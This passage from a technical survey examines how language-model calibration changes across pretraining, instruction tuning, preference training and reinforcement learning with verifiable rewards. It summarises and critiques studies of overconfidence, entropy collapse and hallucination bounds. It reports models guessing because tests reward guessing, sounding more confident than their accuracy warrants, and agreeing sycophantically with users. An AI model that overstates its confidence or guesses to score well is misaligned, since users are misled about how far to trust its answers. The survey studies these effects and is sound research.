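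On ordinary text, models of every size had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. On the Wikipedia names, larger models were clearly more accurate and better calibrated. On MMLU, all eight models scored only slightly above chance, but ECE fell steadily as size increased. The larger models' confidence was lower and varied less, which put it closer to their poor accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models were more aware of what they could not do. A simpler explanation is that these models spread their probability more evenly over the four answer letters, which is enough to make a model well calibrated when its accuracy is at chance.

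The 1.4-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern during training. On ordinary text, ECE dropped very early and stayed low while accuracy kept rising. On MMLU, accuracy barely moved while ECE kept falling, until it rose at the last checkpoint, after 143,000 steps. Zhu and colleagues say this may be a sign of overfitting, but there are no later checkpoints to confirm it. One rise on a test where the model was close to guessing is weak evidence, particularly since ECE stayed low on ordinary text, where overfitting should also appear.

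The effect of size therefore depends on how researchers measure confidence. Token confidence on lettered questions became better calibrated with size in these older models, while sampled confidence on open questions was already well calibrated in small ones. Small models may have had trouble with the lettered format.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. It compared three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on difficult multiple-choice questions, keeping only the questions on which all three gave the same answer. Each model's accuracy was therefore 54.3%, but Brier scores got worse as model size increased. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and according to the paper, questions on which all the models agree are likely to be unusually easy or hard.

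### Why repeated training gives a different result

The pretraining results seem to contradict those for repeated fine-tuning, where Chen and colleagues found that confidence kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. Three differences in the training and the tests explain most of the apparent contradiction.

The effect of more training on calibration depends partly on whether the data is fresh. When most of the text is new, the training loss is close to the loss on held-out text, so excess confidence raises the training loss immediately. When examples are repeated, excess confidence can keep lowering it. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why older image classifiers, which fitted small datasets perfectly, were worse calibrated than models trained on massive datasets.

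Developers also use different measures to decide when to stop training. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that language-model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Classifier developers usually care about the error rate, and often keep training while the loss gets worse. In Soudry and colleagues' 4,000-epoch run, a developer watching the error rate would have kept the final network, while one watching the loss would have chosen a much earlier one. If language-model developers start training for many passes over the same text, a rising held-out loss would be an early sign of overconfidence.

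The gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on how hard the task is. Ordinary text often has several reasonable next words, so a model can't predict every token correctly, and the loss penalises certainty. Many fine-tuning tasks have one right answer per example, which a large model can learn perfectly. The difficulty of the test matters as well. Once accuracy on a test has stopped rising, any further increase in confidence widens the gap. On MMLU, Pythia's accuracy had hardly begun to rise, and its confidence was high enough that it could fall.

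### When the text is wrong

Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is true. If seven out of ten passages that answer a question repeat a myth, the model gets the lowest loss by being 70% confident in the myth.

TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover it because its questions are not typical of the pretraining text, and that they would expect models to behave differently on it. However, Kadavath and colleagues' largest models had well-calibrated token confidence on TruthfulQA when the questions came with lettered options.

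*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence did much worse and hardly changed with model size. The best temperature for correcting Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence was 0.97 on school science questions, which is almost no correction, but 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

### Errors that build up in long passages

Good calibration on short answers doesn't carry over to long passages. In pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that a person wrote. When it writes a passage, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes.

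*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's average loss on human text with its entropy, which is its expected average loss on text it writes itself. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely over possible next tokens. In a calibrated model, the two averages are equal. In base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, entropy was too high and kept growing as the passage continued, so the models were underconfident by this measure. Too much entropy tends to make text incoherent.

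Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the writing goes off course whenever it produces a token that appeared only once in training. The chance of producing such a token depends on how common rare tokens are. If the token of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance after m training examples is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

When α is close to 1, as it was in Cao and colleagues' samples of encyclopedia articles and stories, the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely reduces the chance. For computer code, α was about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3, so a thousand times as much data would cut the chance to a tenth.

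The measurements roughly agreed with this. As models got larger, the calibration error shrank with an exponent of about −0.05 on the two kinds of prose and −0.3 on code. Even with an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets can't firmly establish the link between rare tokens and calibration, but the slow improvement on prose appeared in all four model families they tested.

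Instruction tuning lowers entropy, which helps models write long, coherent text, but the tuning also raises their loss on human text. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy was too low. Cao and colleagues proved that a procedure could in theory correct entropy without raising the loss, if another model can predict future entropy accurately. The procedure would be far too slow to use in practice.

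### Why a calibrated model still makes false statements

Even a perfectly calibrated base model would make things up. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assumed that the training text contains no errors and at most one such fact per document.

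Their proof relies on an old statistical result: the share of examples in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of how often new examples will be absent from it. If 20% of the facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the facts in new text will be absent from the training text. To match the text, a calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements absent from its training text. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and false possibilities vastly outnumber true ones, so most of the ones it produces will be false.

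OpenAI's paper on hallucination extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364, so if s is 20% and N is one billion, the error rate must be at least 18.9% minus δ. As before, pretraining should keep δ small because δ equals the slope of the loss as the model's higher probabilities are scaled up or down together. If δ is not zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss.

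These limits apply only to some kinds of facts. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make up facts that appear repeatedly in its training text, or to get arithmetic wrong. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one general form of their bound gives no useful limit when the training text is large compared with the number of possible statements, though a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts removes this problem.

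A model can make up a fact without having high confidence in it. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Any one of them would look like a definite answer to a user, but the disagreement among them shows low sampled confidence.

OpenAI argues that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up answers in a reliable database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would avoid them. But it would not be calibrated in the sense of the theorem, because its replies would no longer follow the distribution of the training text.

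## Instruction tuning and training on human preferences

A base model's token confidence tends to match its accuracy because the pretraining loss penalises any mismatch on fresh text. The two further steps that turn a base model into an assistant weaken this penalty. Instruction tuning still uses cross-entropy loss, but on far fewer examples and often for several epochs. Preference training uses a different objective.

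### What each step rewards

An instruction-tuning set usually pairs each request with a single reply. A request to suggest a name for a cat has many good answers, but the loss on that example is lowest when the model gives all its probability to the one in the data. Repeated passes let the model memorise these replies, and it can then lower the loss further by becoming more certain of them.

Preference training has no term that rewards true probabilities. In DPO, the loss for one pair of replies is

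$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here π is the probability the model now gives a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before DPO, y_w is the reply that raters preferred, y_l is the other reply, and β is a setting that developers choose. The loss depends only on how much the probabilities of the two replies have changed relative to each other.

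Suppose a model starts out giving two replies 50% each, and raters prefer reply A in 60% of comparisons. The average loss is lowest when σ equals 0.6, which happens when the term in square brackets equals ln(1.5)/β. If β is 1, the trained model would give A a probability of 60%. If β is 0.1, a common choice, the odds in favour of A would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. If raters prefer A in every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the probability of A approaches 100%.

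RLHF has a similar effect. It usually uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which makes replies more likely when they score better than expected. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that repeated updates turn even a slight advantage into near-certainty.

Both kinds of preference training also depend on what people like, which is not always what is correct. If raters prefer confident replies to hedged ones, training makes the model more likely to sound confident even when it is wrong.

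### Instruction tuning on its own

Zhu and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, for three epochs on each of two datasets, using equal numbers of examples. One dataset, Alpaca, contains requests and replies that an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people. The other, OpenAssistant, contains conversations written by thousands of volunteers. The researchers measured token confidence on the same three tasks they had used for Pythia.

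Accuracy stayed roughly level while ECE generally rose, so the change was in confidence. In almost every run, ECE rose further with more epochs. Training on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, calibration on MMLU was better than the base model's, and it became worse only later. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more damage because its examples are so alike, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, nearly stopped the decline in calibration, with ECE often changing by only about 0.001 as the epochs went on.

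The effect also appears in languages that are unlikely to be in the tuning data. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three small open models on instruction sets that were mostly in widely used languages, including OpenHermes and Tulu 3. They measured token confidence on two translated versions of MMLU. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy did not.

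Huang and colleagues describe the accuracy gains as marginal or non-existent, but their averages across languages are more mixed. On the four-option test in 42 languages, accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points and ECE rose for every model. The largest change was in Gemma 2 2B after tuning on OpenHermes. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.2% and its ECE from 0.051 to 0.317, which implies its confidence rose by roughly 30 points. On a harder test with up to ten options, accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points, and the ECE of one model, Mistral 7B, fell slightly.

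Label smoothing trains the model to give the next token in the example reply about 90% of the probability instead of 100%, and to spread the rest evenly over all tokens. In the worst case, Gemma, this cut ECE from 0.317 to 0.044 and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The result supports the idea that training the model to be certain of a single reply causes much of the overconfidence.

Xie and colleagues found that the same kind of training can improve calibration. They tuned Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on examples from the seven tasks they later tested it on. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.6% when the model trained on its own correct solutions, but fell to 83.1% when it trained on the solutions supplied with the dataset.

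This is compatible with the other two results. Training with cross-entropy calibrates a model for data like its training examples. Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same tasks, whereas Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tuned models on general requests and tested them on exam questions. Developers can't collect examples of everything people will ask an assistant, so ordinary use is closer to the second setup.

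### Released chat models

The best-known evidence on calibration after training is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They use the probabilities GPT-4 gave to each of the four option letters on a subset of MMLU questions. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, where confidence matches accuracy. After post-training, which included RLHF, the points lie well away from it.

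RLHF barely changed accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of a range of school and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. If the MMLU questions followed the same pattern, the change in confidence shown in the charts came with almost no gain in accuracy. RLHF made the model much more accurate on TruthfulQA, but the calibration charts don't cover that test.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on the base and released versions of six newer open models, measuring token confidence on MMLU.

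| | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose for all six models, but so did ECE, though ECE rose less for the larger model in each family. The tuned versions in the table used the chat template, the formatting that labels text as the user's or the assistant's. To check whether the template caused the rise in ECE, the researchers also tested the tuned models without it. Tuning alone raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and ECE by 0.131. Adding the template raised them by a further 1.1 points and 0.027, so most of the increase in ECE came from the training.

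These figures count the model's confidence in all four options, not only the one it chose. The four probabilities add up to about 100% and exactly one option is right, so average confidence and average accuracy are both about 25% for any model, and the overconfidence gap is always close to zero. A high ECE here means the probabilities are too high for the favoured option and too low for the others. This ECE isn't directly comparable with one based only on chosen answers.

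Stated confidence also became less well calibrated. When the researchers asked the models to give a percentage for each option in turn, average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the change to instruction tuning, but developers usually also apply preference training or other reinforcement learning before releasing a model, so the comparison shows the combined effect of everything that follows pretraining.

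### Preference training and assured wording

Studies that isolate preference training disagree about its effect on calibration. Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to their Alpaca-tuned model for three epochs and found no significant change in ECE, while accuracy again stayed roughly level. This was a mild test. They trained with LoRA, which had already limited the damage from instruction tuning, and used GPT-4's rankings instead of human ones. The model was also badly calibrated before RLHF.

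DPO seems more harmful to calibration. The DPO version of Mistral 7B was worse calibrated than the instruction-tuned version, and *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports significant overconfidence in a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. The paper attributes this to "preference collapse", in which a model concentrates on the preferred reply and neglects alternatives that might be right.

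These results concern token confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the reward models that score replies during RLHF contribute to high stated confidence. They took replies that people had already compared and made two copies of each, identical except for an added line giving a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score above the other, even when people had rejected the reply. When the better reply had the low confidence score and the worse reply had the high one, the reward models rated the worse reply higher much more often than without the scores.

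That preference can affect a model's stated confidence only if the model states its confidence during training. Leng and colleagues used PPO to train two versions of Llama 3 8B. One was trained on ordinary requests. For the other, a quarter of the single-turn requests also asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored stated confidence too. They tested both versions on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the results with reasoning for three of the sets.

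| | School mathematics | Common sense | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | | | |
| Before PPO | 54.8% | 71.0% | 41.7% |
| Ordinary PPO | 73.9% | 73.6% | 41.1% |
| PPO with confidence requests | 74.3% | 71.9% | 40.8% |
| **ECE of stated confidence** | | | |
| Before PPO | 0.437 | 0.193 | 0.444 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.257 | 0.177 | 0.473 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.255 | 0.265 | 0.554 |

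Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. For this model, however, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and accuracy rose in 10. In mathematics, accuracy rose by 19 points. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence went from about 98% to nearly 100%, so it started too high to rise as much as accuracy did.

When the training included requests for confidence, the result reversed, and ECE rose in 9 of the 12 comparisons. On the common-sense questions, accuracy rose by only 1 point, while average confidence, calculated the same way, rose from about 90% to 98%. This is the clearest evidence that a reward model that scores confident answers higher can raise stated confidence independently of accuracy. The effect of ordinary PPO also depended on the model. When Mistral 7B answered without reasoning, ECE rose on five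 of the six sets, by at most 0.017, and accuracy changed by at most about a point.

Most users don't ask a model to state its confidence as a number, so they have to judge it from the wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that finished models hedged without being asked in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were more likely to be wrong (64.0%, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones). But three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. The study didn't compare models before and after training, so it can't show how much of this confident wording came from preference training.

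### More trust in the model's own answers

Confidence also depends on whether the chat template presents an answer as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the tuned models a question with one of its four options as the answer and asked how likely that answer was to be right. They tested all four options in both roles, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference in confidence.

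The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. The average difference was 18.1 points when they gave a percentage and 26.8 points when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". It was 15.8 points when the researchers used the probability of the word "true" instead of a stated answer. Only one of the four options can be right, so the models' confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the models' own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

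Chat models often agree too readily with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. If sycophancy had been the main influence here, the models would have been more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right, because otherwise it would have given a different one. That inference is reasonable for answers the model really chose, but in this test the researchers had supplied every option, and three out of four were wrong.

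The same bias appeared on school mathematics, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, though it was usually smaller. It also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with a difference of 11.2 points for percentages. The experiment compared two ways of presenting an answer to tuned models, so it doesn't establish that tuning created the bias. An easy partial remedy is to paste a model's answer into a new user message before asking how likely the answer is to be right.

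### Why guessing scores better than "I don't know"

OpenAI gives another reason why assistants answer when they are unsure. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, the expected score for guessing is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

The expected score for "I don't know" is 0, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI examined ten widely used tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair reply containing made-up facts. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when its search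 finds nothing.

The paper proposes that each test question state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2, and one with a 60% chance has an expected score of −0.6, so a model should give the first and decline to give the second.

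Such a penalty would reverse o4-mini's narrow lead over gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. With a threshold of 50%, where an error loses one point, o4-mini would score −51 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, although neither model was answering under that rule.

The calculation is sound, but it establishes the best policy for a test-taker, not how strongly tests influence training. The incentive has an effect only if developers train towards these tests or use the scores to choose between versions of a model, and the paper doesn't measure how much they do. Its argument also explains guessing better than it explains high stated confidence. Ordinary grading gives the same answer the same score whether the model says it is "95% sure" or "30% sure", so other pressures, such as a reward model that scores confident-sounding answers higher, can push the stated number up.

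Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose keeping the existing scores and publishing a calibration score beside each one. They regard this as compatible with a penalty for errors, which would discourage guessing. A calibration score would also expose a model that answers every question and claims to be 95% sure each time.

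## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) typically scores answers only on whether they are correct, as most tests do, so a lucky guess earns as much as a correct answer the model was sure of.

### How GRPO works

Most studies of RLVR and confidence use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It repeats four steps for each question:

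1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the tokens in answers with a negative one.

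In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is its score, r̄ is the group's average and σ is the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

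GRPO also limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The original version included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but many researchers now leave it out. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective pulls the model's probabilities back toward their starting values.

### Why certainty earns the most reward

Suppose a model can't tell the questions in some class apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. If the model answers A with probability p, its accuracy is

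$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

If answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B the other 40%, cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability p of 0.6. The model is then perfectly calibrated, and sampling answers in those proportions gives an accuracy of 52%. But accuracy keeps rising with p, so a model that maximises its reward always answers A and is right 60% of the time. Moving p from 0.6 to 1 raises the model's confidence in A by 40 points and its accuracy by 8.

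GRPO pushes the model towards this optimum. With large groups, and before the division by σ, A's advantage averaged over all the questions is 0.2(1 − p) and B's is −0.2p. At p = 0.6, these are +0.08 and −0.12. A's advantage shrinks as p grows but stays positive until p reaches 1.

This training doesn't improve accuracy for someone who samples many answers and takes the most common one. The most common answer was already A before training, so accuracy stays at 60% while sampled confidence rises from 60% to 100%.

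Real training can also teach a model to tell the two kinds of question apart, so that it answers both correctly and its certainty is justified. Whether the overconfidence gap widens therefore depends on how much the training adds new ability and how much it concentrates probability on answers the model already favoured. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this concentration as a common practical result of maximising expected reward.

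### A jump at 50%

The comparison by Xie and colleagues includes a close match to the 60/40 example. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same data from seven tasks, separately with supervised fine-tuning (SFT, which applies cross-entropy loss to correct answers), GRPO and DPO. The data included requests to judge whether the model's own answer was correct, "Yes" or "No", and GRPO rewarded correct judgements. If a certain kind of answer is right 60% of the time, always saying "Yes" gets more reward than saying "Yes" 60% of the time.

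On trivia questions, confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The researchers sorted each model's answers by confidence and split them into tenths. The table shows the middle of the range.

| Tenth, from least confident | GRPO: share right | GRPO: confidence | SFT: share right | SFT: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 16.7% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 22.8% |
| 4th | 30.2% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 31.2% |
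| 5th | 44.4% | 1.1% | 44.0% | 45.7% |
| 6th | 66.6% | 95.9% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
| 7th | 79.5% | 100.0% | 81.3% | 78.4% |

After GRPO, confidence jumped from near zero to near certainty as accuracy passed 50%, the point where "Yes" starts to earn more reward than "No". After SFT on the same data, confidence followed accuracy closely.

The averages over all seven tasks look less dramatic:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
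|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell after both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although Xie and colleagues write that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. The starting model was already overconfident and had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows the effect of further training on such a model. On common-sense questions, for instance, GRPO raised average confidence from 97.9% to 99.0% and accuracy from 78.2% to 80.2%.

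The researchers attribute the lower ECE after GRPO to higher accuracy. That explanation fits most of the tasks but not the trivia questions, where ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 although accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. The starting model's confidence jumped too early, at an accuracy of about 30%, and GRPO moved the jump closer to 50%. This lowered ECE without making the confidence any less extreme.

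### Which moved faster in mathematics

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, with the model's long-reasoning mode switched off. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the model's mean token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%. Accuracy rose faster than confidence, by 15 points compared with about 10, so the gap between them narrowed slightly, from about 60 points to about 56.

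Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training made overconfidence worse. They rely on positive calibration error (PCE), a version of ECE that counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy. They introduced it because ECE can fall simply because accuracy improves. Their text gives a rise in PCE from 0.312 to 0.362 for AIME 2024, but those figures match the average over five mathematics tests. On AIME 2024 alone, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505. The five-test averages depend on which kind of confidence one uses:

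| | Token confidence, before | Token confidence, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Measured by PCE, overconfidence rose for token confidence and fell by a similar amount for stated confidence. AUROC fell for both, which is the only consistent sign of harm.

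The levels of token confidence are also hard to interpret. The paper defines token confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. For a 1,000-token solution with a typical token probability of 0.98, that product is about two billionths, so a mean of 0.88 almost certainly comes from an average per token. Such an average measures how predictable the wording is, not the chance that the answer is right, so subtracting accuracy from it has no clear meaning.

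The figures are also inconsistent. A gap of 60 points requires an ECE of at least 0.60, but the reported ECE on AIME 2024 before training is 0.461. Under the paper's formula, PCE can't be larger than ECE, yet after training PCE is 0.505 and ECE is 0.370. Ma and colleagues must have calculated these quantities in different ways. Their results are good evidence that token probabilities became more concentrated, but weak evidence about the size of the overconfidence gap.

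### Two propositions about the cause

Ma and colleagues also offer two propositions to explain overconfidence after RLVR. For the "mode collapse" proposition, they assume a single question, a reward of 0 or 1 for the whole response, and a model that can give any probability to any response. They state that if nothing in the objective rewards variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on one correct response.

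Their proof supports a weaker conclusion. A model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward as one that always writes the same correct response, so maximizing the reward only requires eliminating wrong responses. On that single question, the model would then be certain and always right, so it would be perfectly calibrated.

Overconfidence appears only when the certainty spreads to other questions. Ma and colleagues argue that it does spread, because a small change to a question barely changes the model's probabilities but can change the right answer. The 60/40 example is an extreme case, in which the model does not distinguish between the questions.

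The "gradient conflict" proposition is about the direction in which training moves the model. It assumes that the model's average confidence on a question is higher than its accuracy, and that its right responses tend to be more confident than its wrong ones. Ma and colleagues then compare the change that most improves accuracy with the change that most improves calibration. The inner product of the two, which is negative when they pull against each other, is

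$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

Here ℓ is the calibration penalty, c is average confidence, R is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and φ is the confidence of each response. Both factors are positive under the assumptions, so the product is negative. This means that making right responses more common also makes confident responses more common, even though better calibration would require less confidence.

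However, the derivation leaves out how rising accuracy affects the calibration penalty. Suppose half the responses to a question are right, with a confidence of 0.95, and half are wrong, with a confidence of 0.85. Average confidence is 0.90, 40 points above accuracy. If training makes 60% of the responses right, average confidence rises to 0.91 and the gap shrinks to 31 points. As long as each response keeps its own confidence, a shift like this can never raise average confidence faster than accuracy, so the gap can widen only if the responses themselves become more confident.

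The proposition therefore better supports the narrower claim that a reward for accuracy works against any attempt to lower average confidence. This conflict is the basis for DCPO, the researchers' method of training confidence separately from accuracy.

### Why the final answer is always certain

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon and elsewhere looked for the cause in the model's reasoning. They used tasks that end in a single choice, such as an option letter or "safe" versus "unsafe", and defined confidence as the probability of that final token. They trained three released Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 examples for each kind of task.

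GRPO raised accuracy and lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test set. On common-sense questions, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7%, and its ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.244. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence rose from about 97.4% to 98.1%. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that GRPO reduced ECE mainly by improving accuracy and left the models as overconfident as before. On the same questions, SFT raised the smallest model's accuracy only to 68.6% but cut its ECE to 0.074.

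They then sampled 64 responses to each training question from the models as released, to test whether GRPO could have found better-calibrated answers to reinforce. Depending on the model and the dataset, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses gave the final token a probability above 0.99. GRPO learns only from responses the model writes, so it had almost no examples of moderate confidence to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly argues that, for stated confidence, training can reinforce only the numbers a model already produces.

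To find out why nearly every response ended in certainty, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning on one question with reasoning from another question that had led to a different choice. The model switched to the new choice in 92% to 100% of cases and was still almost certain of it. They conclude that the final token just gives the conclusion of the reasoning. Its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to a choice and no longer reflects any doubt about whether the reasoning is sound.

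The models trained with SFT chose an answer directly, while those trained with GRPO reasoned first. Some of the difference in their calibration may therefore come from the reasoning rather than the training method, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning can also make the wording of the reasoning itself more certain. Researchers track this with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

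$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) treats lower entropy as higher confidence. For example, entropy is 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 50%, but 0.06 when their probabilities are 99% and 1%.

Entropy often falls sharply during RLVR, a drop researchers call entropy collapse. In one run in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The process is self-reinforcing because a model writes its most likely tokens most often. When an answer succeeds, training usually credits those tokens and makes them even more likely. The model then tries fewer alternatives and has fewer chances to find a better answer.

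In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured its confidence in right and wrong solutions by their average token probabilities. Before training, right solutions generally had higher probabilities. Training raised the probabilities of both right and wrong solutions and narrowed the gap between them. Adding a small reward for low entropy strengthened both effects, while rewarding high entropy weakened them.

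Entropy can fall sharply while accuracy barely improves. GRPO can update a model several times from the same batch of answers. When Jin and colleagues increased the number of updates per batch from one to four, final entropy fell from 0.118 to 0.018. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose only from 44.1% to 45.0%, and the chance of finding at least one right answer in 64 tries fell from 74.4% to 71.3%.

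Accuracy can also rise without a collapse in entropy. Jin and colleagues trained one copy of the model only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and another only on tokens with zero or negative ones. Final entropy was 0.015 for the first copy and 0.884 for the second. Average accuracy rose from 20.4% before training to 42.3% and 42.7%, respectively. A method that rewarded entropy whenever it fell below its starting level reached 45.4%, slightly more than ordinary GRPO. In these experiments, the model could more than double its accuracy without becoming certain, even though certainty is optimal when a model can't tell questions apart.

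### Ranking right and wrong answers

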